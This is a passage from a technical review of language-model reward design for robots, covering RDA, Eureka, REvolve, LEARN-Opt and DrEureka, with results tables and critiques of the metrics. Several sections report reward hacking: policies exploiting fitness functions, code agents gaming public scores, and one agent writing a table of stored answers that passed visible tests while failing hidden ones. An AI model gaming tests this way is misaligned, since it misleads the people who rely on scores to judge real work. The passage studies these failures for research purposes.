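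The new code is still only an approximation. It measures contact by each hand's distance from the centre of the box's rear face, so a hand can score well without touching anything. Placing the hands 20 cm to either side of the centre is a sensible way to push a box, but a robot that did this would get only about 37% of the forward reward.

During the search on this task, RDA's success rate reached 100% within the first two rounds, while its alignment started at about 0.30 and rose to 0.68 by the end. The success rate alone could not have guided this improvement, because it was already at its maximum.

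| Method | Arm tasks: alignment | Arm tasks: success | Humanoid tasks: alignment | Humanoid tasks: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 90% | 0.70 | 42% |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 87% | 0.47 | 52% |
| Human-written shaped reward | 0.68 | 74% | 0.16 | 5% |
| Sparse reward | 0.28 | 17% | 0.07 | 0% |

The text of the paper gives the human-written rewards slightly higher figures on the humanoid tasks (0.25 and 8%), but the results for the individual tasks agree with the table. The averages also hide large differences between tasks. These are the seven most informative, with success first and alignment second:

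| Task | RDA | Eureka | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver a package | 100%, 0.67 | 95%, 0.29 | 0%, 0.04 |
| Push an object | 67%, 0.96 | 80%, 0.79 | 20%, 0.42 |
| Go through a door | 0%, 0.17 | 0%, 0.29 | 0%, 0.17 |
| Make a basketball shot | 0%, 1.00 | 33%, 0.50 | 0%, 0.00 |
| Stand a peg upright | 100%, 1.00 | 100%, 0.46 | 100%, 0.96 |
| Insert a peg | 67%, 0.50 | 99%, 0.88 | 15%, 0.00 |
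| Plug in a charger | 67%, 1.00 | 0%, 0.33 | 0%, 0.00 |

Eureka's policies had high success but poor alignment on two tasks, delivering the package and standing a peg upright. On 10 of the 12 arm tasks, their alignment was at least 0.88. These results are direct evidence that a reward search can exploit its fitness function but often doesn't.

### How far to trust the alignment scores

To reduce bias, Lee and colleagues used GPT-5 to choose reward functions during the search and GPT-4.1 to rate the final policies. For each task, GPT-4.1 gave 60 ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, based on three seeds, five videos per seed and four ratings per video. However, OpenAI made both models, and they are used for almost the same task, judging whether a video matches an instruction. RDA therefore has an advantage on alignment, much as Eureka has one on success, and the study includes no human ratings to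 compare with the alignment scores.

Some of the ratings are clearly wrong. RDA's basketball policies are rated as perfectly aligned but never score a basket, although the rating guide reserves the top mark for videos in which the robot achieves every goal. Lee and colleagues report that the reward for catching the ball kept the robot from trying to throw it. Without this task, RDA's lead over Eureka on the humanoid tasks shrinks from 0.23 to 0.14.

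RDA's charger policies also have perfect alignment but fail a third of the time. The plug must be within 5 millimetres of its final position, and a model watching a video could easily misjudge that distance.

A search can over-optimise a VLM's score too. GPT-5 both writes the rewards and judges the resulting behaviour, and in the essay experiment by Pan and colleagues, a model that both wrote and judged the essays overrated them. A separate grader can reveal such inflated scores only if it makes different errors.

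RDA seems to work because of the visual check. On the package and charger tasks combined, giving Eureka access to the best policy from the previous round raised alignment from 0.31 to 0.35. Adding the visual check raised it to 0.82, and dividing the tasks into subtasks raised it to 0.84. These differences are probably too large for the grader's mistakes to explain.

Lee and colleagues also varied the number of candidates per round on the same two tasks, which comes closest to measuring intent against the size of a reward search:

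| Candidates per round | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.58 | 51% |
| 4 | 0.74 | 90% |
| 8 | 0.84 | 100% |

More search improved both measures. (The 100% conflicts with the results for the individual tasks, which average 83%.) But RDA selects for behaviour that matches the instruction, so the experiment doesn't test whether selecting for success makes behaviour worse. Testing that would require running Eureka with more and more candidates and grading the winners for alignment, but Lee and colleagues ran it with only one budget.

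### Whether reward code supplies the missing common sense

One reply to the argument is that a language model writes common sense into its reward code that is missing from the fitness function F. For example, the energy penalty that GPT-4 added for Eureka's running humanoid affects how the policy moves, even though F ignores energy use. Another reply is that a search tries few candidates. If a model writes a particular harmful function once in 10,000 tries, 80 independent tries have less than a 1% chance of producing it.

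The package task shows the limits of this reply. In Lee and colleagues' version of Eureka, GPT-5 received the full instruction, including the requirement to maintain contact, and the robot still threw the package. On the task of standing a peg upright, the human-written reward and Eureka's both led to 100% success, but the human-written reward had an alignment of 0.96 and Eureka's only 0.46. Eureka's rewards had better alignment than human-written ones on average, but much of that advantage comes from tasks on which the human-written reward failed.

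Refinement may remove the common sense that the language model put into its first reward functions. Candidates after the first round are not independent, because the model has seen which changes raised the fitness score. If a penalty for rough movement lowers that score by slowing the robot down, the model can raise the score by weakening the penalty. The model's common sense is therefore a better safeguard against over-optimisation in a single batch of candidates than in a search of many rounds.

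### Longer searches for better programs

The closest measurements of how the gap changes during a search come from studies of agents that optimise ordinary programs. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), Zhao, Srikanth, Wu and Jiang had three language models improve programs over 100 steps. The agents saw a public score, while the researchers withheld a second one closer to the real goal.

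On 43 tasks from KernelBench, the agent had to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. The public score measured the kernel by itself, and the private score measured whether it made training a whole model faster. On ten optimisation problems from ALE-Bench, the public score used a few test cases and the private score used the full set.

The researchers counted a run as reward hacking if its public score improved but its private score did not. The rate was 73.8% on KernelBench and 46.8% on ALE-Bench. On KernelBench, the share of runs with only a public gain grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The paper also describes these last two figures as the gap between public and private success rates, which may explain why even 57.8% is below 73.8%.

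The definition counts some real improvements as reward hacking. If a kernel takes up 2% of training time, making it twice as fast speeds up the whole run by about 1%, which measurement noise could hide. Part of the growth is also unsurprising, because more runs have found some public gain after 100 steps than after 10. The figures show that extra search often fails to bring real gains, but they don't show that real performance falls.

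Asking the model to review its own history for signs of reward hacking had mixed results. On KernelBench, the rate of reward hacking fell from 78.5% to about 60% in two of four versions and rose slightly in the other two. On ALE-Bench, one version raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) is a clearer test, with 30 larger programming tasks that range from a parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine the same features. A program that meets the written specification should pass both, so the gap between the two pass rates measures how much the visible tests overstate the program's quality.

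Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but more search did not eliminate the gap. In several settings, the gap grew among the worst tenth of programs.

On one task, the agent had to write a C compiler. During the search, it wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it wrote a 2,900-line table that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Because the search selected programs by score, it chose the table over the genuine compiler.

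Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database, for example, passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The gap between visible and hidden test scores was smaller for stronger models. Adding visible tests that combined features reduced the gap from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but increased it by 25 points on the compiler task.

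### Whether the same happens in reward search

These results may not apply to reward search, because the fitness function scores the trained policy rather than the code the language model writes. A coding agent can write the answers to its tests into the program, but a reward function can only change what a policy learns, and the policy still has to perform the task in a simulator. Reward searches are also often shorter, with 80 candidates in a standard Eureka run.

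There are also reasons to expect the problem to be worse. PPO tries millions of actions for each candidate and can discover tricks no programmer would think of. A language model may then strengthen a trick without recognising it, because Eureka's feedback contains numbers but no pictures. Both kinds of search keep whatever scores highest, the step that mattered in the compiler example.

Longer optimisation doesn't always increase reward hacking. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a search that rewrites the software around a language model and selects new versions by a numerical grade. To limit exploitation, the search selects agents using a different signal from the one they optimise during a task. On kernel tasks not used for selection, later versions hacked less often than earlier ones. The paper doesn't identify which changes were responsible.

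Some precautions take little effort. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for users of the program-evolving system AlphaEvolve, warns that a search may raise one part of a weighted score and neglect the rest, or break a rule because doing so adds more to the score than the penalty removes. It recommends hiding the scoring code from the language model and checking winners on held-out data. ARBO already prevents the model from accessing its scoring. This stops the model from tampering with the score, but it doesn't stop a robot from scoring well by throwing a package, which requires no tampering.

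Held-out tests also have to measure the right thing. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark where coding agents can easily cheat, held-out tests did very little to improve the detection of reward hacking, while a language-model judge worked well in clear cases. In the package example, scoring another thousand deliveries with the same success measure would not reveal the throwing, but recording the package's highest speed, or how long both hands touch it, would. If the search also selects on those measurements, however, they become part of the fitness function, and checking the result again requires a new measurement.

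## Human judgement, missing metrics and real robots

Measuring a package's speed can reveal that a robot is throwing it, but someone has to anticipate throwing to include that measurement. *REvolve* describes a more general dilemma: a reward search needs a fitness function, but a designer who could write a good one could arguably write a good reward just as easily. The search would then work only on tasks where it wasn't needed. Researchers have tried to address this by asking people to judge the behaviour or by having a language model write the metric. They have also tested policies on real robots, where errors in the simulator show up.

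### When checking is easier than shaping

The dilemma does not hold for tasks that are easy to check. In one of *REvolve*'s tasks, a simulated robot hand must unlatch and open a door. Checking success takes one comparison, whether the hinge has turned more than 1.35 radians (about 77 degrees). The fitness score also depends on speed. It is 1 if the door opens within 50 time steps, falls steadily to 0.5 at 400 steps, and is 0 for failure. The human-written shaped reward takes far more decisions, because the designer has to choose a weight for each of its terms: the palm's distance from the handle, the hinge's distance from its target, a penalty for fast joint movement, and three bonuses for different opening angles.

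Good driving is hard to measure, as well as hard to write a reward for. *REvolve*'s fitness function for a simulated car gives full marks for a speed between 8 and 11.5 metres per second and for staying within half a metre of the route. It averages the two scores and subtracts a point for a collision. The formula doesn't include steering, so a car that swerves half a metre to each side can score as well as one that drives straight.

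A test in heavy traffic shows a more serious flaw. *REvolve* trained new policies there with reward functions from the earlier search, and a person drove the same route for comparison:

| Driver | Fitness | Average length of drive (out of 1,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.75 | 1,000 |
| Policy trained with REvolve's reward | 0.68 | 135 |
| Policy trained with Eureka's reward | 0.57 | 99 |
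| Policy trained with the human-written reward | 0.48 | 71 |

REvolve's policy has nearly the same fitness score as the human driver, but its drives ended after an average of 135 steps, while the human finished every drive. A drive ends early only after a collision or a speeding violation. The fitness formula scores each time step, so if the published score is an average over those steps, a crash at the end of 135 good steps lowers it by only about 0.01.

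Writing this fitness function did not produce a good reward either, although both formulas use speed and distance from the route. *REvolve* reports 17 sets of weights for the human-written reward, and the fitness of the resulting policies ranged from 0.26 to 0.65, though some of that spread may be luck in training. The dilemma is therefore probably wrong about effort, since a measure is easier to write than a reward even when they share variables, but in driving it is also easy to write a bad measure.

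### Turning preferences into a fitness score

REvolve's main version uses people instead of a formula to judge policies. A rater watches two video clips of 30 to 40 seconds, each showing a different policy, and picks the better one or declares a tie. The rater also ticks boxes for aspects of the behaviour that are satisfactory or need work. A program turns the ticked boxes into sentences, which GPT-4 receives when it revises the corresponding reward function.

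The choices become fitness scores through the Elo system, best known from chess. Every policy starts with a rating of 1,500. If policies A and B have ratings σ_A and σ_B, A's expected result is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((σ_B − σ_A)/400)),

and after the comparison A's new rating is

σ_A + 32 · (result − E_A),

where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Suppose A has 1,500 points and B has 1,600. Then E_A is 0.36, and the possible updates are:

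| Rater's choice | Change for A | New rating of A | New rating of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | +20.5 | 1,520.5 | 1,579.5 |
| Tie | +4.5 | 1,504.5 | 1,595.5 |
| B is better | −11.5 | 1,488.5 | 1,611.5 |

An unexpected win moves the ratings more than an expected one. Comparing policies from different generations puts them all on the same scale, and raters' earlier choices remain useful. If raters gave marks out of ten instead, they would have to adjust their standards as the policies improved.

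Ten raters each judged 20 pairs per generation, making 1,400 choices over seven generations, or 12.5 for each of the 112 reward functions. At about 70 seconds a pair, that is roughly 15 minutes of viewing per reward function. Training one driving policy took about 50 hours on one processor, so viewing added little to the total time. In Isaac Gym, where Eureka evaluates 80 candidates in less than a day, viewing would take about as long as training.

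### What the raters preferred

After the search, a new group of raters compared the best policy from each method. The versions labelled "Auto" used a hand-written fitness function and training statistics instead of human feedback.

| Method | Driving | Running humanoid | Opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1,586 | – | – |
| REvolve | 1,575 | 1,586 | 1,594 |
| REvolve Auto | 1,529 | 1,514 | 1,524 |
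| Eureka with human feedback | 1,499 | 1,557 | 1,522 |
| Eureka Auto | 1,411 | 1,434 | 1,443 |
| Human-written reward | 1,397 | 1,407 | 1,415 |

The Elo formula converts these gaps into expected preferences. With REvolve's search method, raters would prefer the human-feedback policy 57% of the time for driving and 60% for the other two tasks. With Eureka's method, the figures are 62%, 67% and 61%. Human feedback therefore helped moderately in all six comparisons.

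A single choice can move each rating by more than 16 points, which is enough to reverse the smaller gaps. If one more rater had preferred REvolve's car to the human driver, the two would have changed places. One more vote for Eureka's humanoid would also have put it ahead of REvolve's. The searches used only two seeds, so the ratings are weak evidence of how a new search would turn out.

The human versions differed from the automatic ones both in how they selected reward functions and in what GPT-4 read about them. *REvolve* reports that the human versions also scored higher on the hand-written fitness functions, although only the automatic versions selected for those scores. This suggests that the comments mattered, because better advice to GPT-4 can explain the higher scores, while better selection can't easily do so. For the humanoid and the hand, the automatic feedback contained little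 about the task beyond speed or the number of steps.

### Written comments in place of training statistics

Ma and colleagues used a much less demanding form of human feedback to teach a humanoid to run with Eureka. A person described in everyday language what the robot should do differently, and this text replaced the reward reflection. GPT-4 wrote one reward function per round instead of 16, so there was no batch to choose from and no need for a fitness function. The procedure became a single chain of rewrites, much like Text2Reward with human comments.

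Twenty students from outside the project then compared two videos in random order, one of the humanoid trained with human comments and one of the best humanoid from ordinary Eureka. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with comments. It ran a little slower, but its gait was steadier and looked safer, as the comments had requested.

The loss of speed matters because F for this task measures only forward progress. The preferred policy therefore scores lower on F, and a search that selects on F would discard it. The study collected twenty votes on only one pair of videos, so it shows which of the two policies people prefer but not how often the procedure produces a policy they like. Measuring that would take several searches, with different people writing the comments.

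### When the model writes its own metric

Some users have neither a metric nor time to watch videos. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, propose having the language model write the metric too. Their method, LEARN-Opt, starts from a plain-language description of the system and the goal, without the environment's source code. It runs a loop modelled on Eureka's, except that nobody supplies the fitness function. LEARN-Opt records the raw states, actions and observations from each candidate's run, and language-model agents use these recordings, the description and the goal to write performance metrics and a rule for ranking the candidates.

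Cardenoso and Caarls report that LEARN-Opt matches or beats Eureka with less prior information. They also report that it can use cheap models to find reward functions that match or beat those from larger models.

They describe automated reward design as a high-variance problem. The average candidate fails, so a user has to run the search several times to find a good one. This fits the key-and-door experiments, where most one-shot functions led to either almost certain success or almost certain failure. High variance also makes the metric more important. If 10% of candidates work, a set of 80 will include about eight good ones, but the search benefits only if the metric ranks one of them first. Choosing between several runs also requires a common metric, because scores from different metrics are not comparable.

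The main risk is that the reward and the metric contain the same mistake. Suppose the goal is to move forward quickly, and the model uses a variable called `speed` that measures motion in any direction. If the reward increases with `speed` and the metric averages it, a robot that runs sideways will score well on both. Sampling more reward functions doesn't help, since the ones with the same mistake will score higher on the metric.

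The size of this risk depends on how often the two mistakes occur together. If a model makes this error 10% of the time and the errors in the two pieces of code are independent, both will contain it in 1% of cases. If both pieces come from the same reading of the description, the figure could approach 10%. Independence is not a safe assumption, because scores in the essay experiment by Pan and colleagues became inflated when the author and the judge worked from the same history.

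LEARN-Opt's agents also receive the recordings before they write the metrics, so they could write a metric that suits whatever the policies happened to do. A user can catch some of these errors without watching every candidate, by reading the metric and checking that it ranks a few known good attempts above known bad ones.

### Safety instructions for a real robot

So far, all the policies in this section have run in simulators. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, trained policies in simulation and then tested them on real robots. Their aim is to maximise

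F_{M*}(A(M, 𝒯, R)),

where M is the simulator, M* is the real world, R is the reward function and 𝒯 is the range of physical conditions that the robot meets in training. GPT-4 chooses both R and 𝒯.

A simulated robot can often score higher by straining its motors or moving unnaturally. DrEureka therefore adds safety instructions to Eureka's prompt. For a four-legged Unitree Go1 that should run at 2 metres per second, the instructions ask for a steady torso at a height of 0.34 metres, smooth leg movements and joints that stay away from their limits. GPT-4's final reward multiplies five parts:

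R = exp(−|v − 2|) · exp(−5|h − 0.34|) · exp(−5e) · L · exp(−0.1d).

Here v is the forward speed, h is the height of the torso, e measures its tilt, and d is the change from the previous action. L is 0 if any joint passes its limit and 1 otherwise. Because the reward is the product of its parts, speed can't make up for bad posture. A robot that runs at exactly 2 metres per second with its torso 14 centimetres too low gets half the reward.

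Without the safety instructions, GPT-4 rewarded forward speed and penalised only rotation and abrupt changes of action. The robot learned to run with three feet and its hip dragging on the ground. The results, before any randomisation of the physics, were:

| Safety instructions | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the real robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| No | 1.83 | 0.00 |
| Yes | 1.70 | 1.21 |

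The robot that was faster in simulation fell on its face at the starting line in the real test, but it would still have scored higher on simulated fitness, F. F sums exp(−(v − 2)²/0.25) over time, so a steady 1.83 metres per second earns 0.89 per step and 1.70 earns 0.70. DrEureka selects reward functions by this score. Its safety instructions only change what GPT-4 proposes, so a candidate without safety terms could still win if it came closer to the target speed of 2 metres per second.

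### Randomised physics

Simulated friction, weight and motor strength never exactly match those of a real robot. Domain randomisation varies them during training, so the policy learns to cope with a range of conditions. If the range is too narrow, the policy may fail on the real robot, but if it is too wide, the policy may learn badly or move with excessive force.

DrEureka first tests the policy from the reward search by changing one physical parameter at a time and recording the lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeds. GPT-4 receives these limits and chooses narrower ranges. In one example, the policy tolerated friction values from 0 to 10, and GPT-4 chose 0.5 to 5 to cover surfaces such as tiles, grass and dirt. The test doesn't check combinations, so a policy that tolerates low friction and weak motors separately may fail when both occur together.

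GPT-4 wrote 16 sets of ranges, and Ma and colleagues trained policies on each and tested them all on a five-metre track:

| Reward | Physics ranges | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | Human-written | 1.32 ± 0.44 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka | Human-written | 1.35 ± 0.16 | 4.83 |
| DrEureka | Full range the policy tolerated | 1.43 ± 0.45 | 4.33 |
| DrEureka | Random choice within those limits | 0.98 ± 0.45 | 2.81 |
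| DrEureka | GPT-4, without the limits | 0.09 ± 0.36 | 0.31 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4, average of 16 sets | 1.66 ± 0.25 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4, best of 16 sets | 1.83 ± 0.07 | 5.00 |

The first two rows differ mainly in the reward. With the same human-written physics ranges, GPT-4's reward barely changed the speed, although the robot got further. Most of the gain in speed came from the physics ranges. GPT-4 needed the tolerance test to choose these well. Without it, 15 of the 16 policies moved so violently that they often triggered the motors' protective shutdown.

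Averaged over the 16 sets, DrEureka's policies ran 26% faster than the human-designed policy. This average is a fairer comparison than the best set, which Ma and colleagues found by testing all 16 on the robot. The average still somewhat favours DrEureka, because its policies trained only for the speed in the test, while the human-designed policy had to learn to run at many speeds.

### A robot hand and a yoga ball

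The second robot was a LEAP hand, an inexpensive four-fingered hand that had to turn a cube without dropping it. The policy receives the angles of the hand's 16 joints but not the cube's position. In 20 seconds, the policy trained with the human-written reward and physics ranges turned the cube 3.24 radians on average, about half a turn. DrEureka's best policy turned it 9.39 radians, or one and a half turns, and held it for the full 20 seconds. The average DrEureka policy turned it 4.67 radians but held it for only 16.3 seconds, while the policy trained with the human design never dropped it. A user who can't test many policies on the hand might reasonably prefer the human design.

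The fitness function for this task stops giving credit above 0.25 radians per second because the simulator sometimes reports extreme and inaccurate rotation speeds. Without the limit, a search could favour policies that triggered those false readings.

Ma and colleagues trained the Go1 to balance on a yoga ball, a task with no existing human design. Isaac Gym can't simulate a soft ball, so they trained the robot on a rigid one and explained the difference to GPT-4 in the prompt. On a real ball, with a person holding a horizontal strap in case it fell, the robot stayed up for 15.4 seconds on average. Outdoors, with its speed limited, it balanced for more than four minutes. These results show that the approach can work on a new task, but without a comparison method they don't show how much of the success is due to the reward.

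### What a real robot reveals

Testing on a real robot replaces the simulator's physics but not the fitness function. It can reveal that a gait depends on unrealistic contact with the ground, that motors can't deliver the forces a policy requires, or that a soft ball behaves differently from a hard one. But if the test measures only where a package lands, a robot that throws the package would still pass.

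DrEureka uses the real robot only at the end, to evaluate the 16 finished designs, so real tests do not guide its reward search. For comparison, Ma and colleagues ran two methods that use real results to decide what to try next, although these tune the physics ranges and not the reward. The cross-entropy method ran for four rounds, each time testing four sets of ranges and moving its search towards the best ones. BayRn, which uses Bayesian optimisation, ran eight initial tests and then eight more, one at a time.

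Starting from the same tolerance limits, the two methods reached 1.46 and 1.28 metres per second, slower than the average for GPT-4's 16 sets. They also took 10 and 20 hours, compared with 3 hours for DrEureka, which trained all its policies in parallel. However, 16 noisy tests are very few for setting 26 numbers, the lower and upper limits of the 13 physical parameters listed in the prompt. The result shows that GPT-4's prior knowledge is valuable when tests are scarce, but feedback from a robot may still be useful.

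The same arrangement could guide a reward search. Testing only the best policy from each round would add real-world trials of five policies to a standard Eureka search, and GPT-4 could receive the results with the reward reflection. A report that the robot fell at the starting line would have given GPT-4 information that was missing from the simulated speed of 1.83 metres per second. The difficulty is safety, because early policies are the most likely to damage the robot.

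### Choosing how to judge a candidate

The options differ in cost, in what they can detect and in how a bad policy can get past them:

| Method | Cost per candidate, after training | What it can detect | How a bad policy can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written fitness | Almost nothing | Whatever the formula measures | By exploiting something the formula omits |
| Comparing clips | About 15 minutes of viewing in REvolve | Visible qualities, such as a smooth gait | By failing rarely or in ways a video doesn't show |
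| One person's comments | One viewing and a few sentences | Visible faults and how to fix them | By suiting one person's taste |
| Metric written by the model | A few model calls | Whatever the model thought to measure | By fitting a mistake shared with the reward |
| Real robot | Supervised trials and a risk of damage | Behaviour that works only in the simulator | By doing well in a short, easy test or on a flawed measure |

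Video is a poor way to find rare failures. If a car crashes once every ten minutes on average, a 35-second clip has about a 6% chance of showing a crash, and 12 separate clips will miss it about half the time. A program can easily check thousands of simulated drives for collisions, but it is much harder to write one that recognises an awkward gait, which a person can see in seconds. A vision-language model, as in the Reward Design Agent, can do some of this viewing, but it also makes mistakes.

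To save time, a program could score all 80 candidates in a Eureka search and a person could compare only the five round winners, which makes ten pairs, or about 12 minutes of viewing. But the fitness function may already have removed the behaviour that people would prefer, as it would have removed the slower humanoid. Raters could check for this by also viewing a few lower-scoring candidates from each round.
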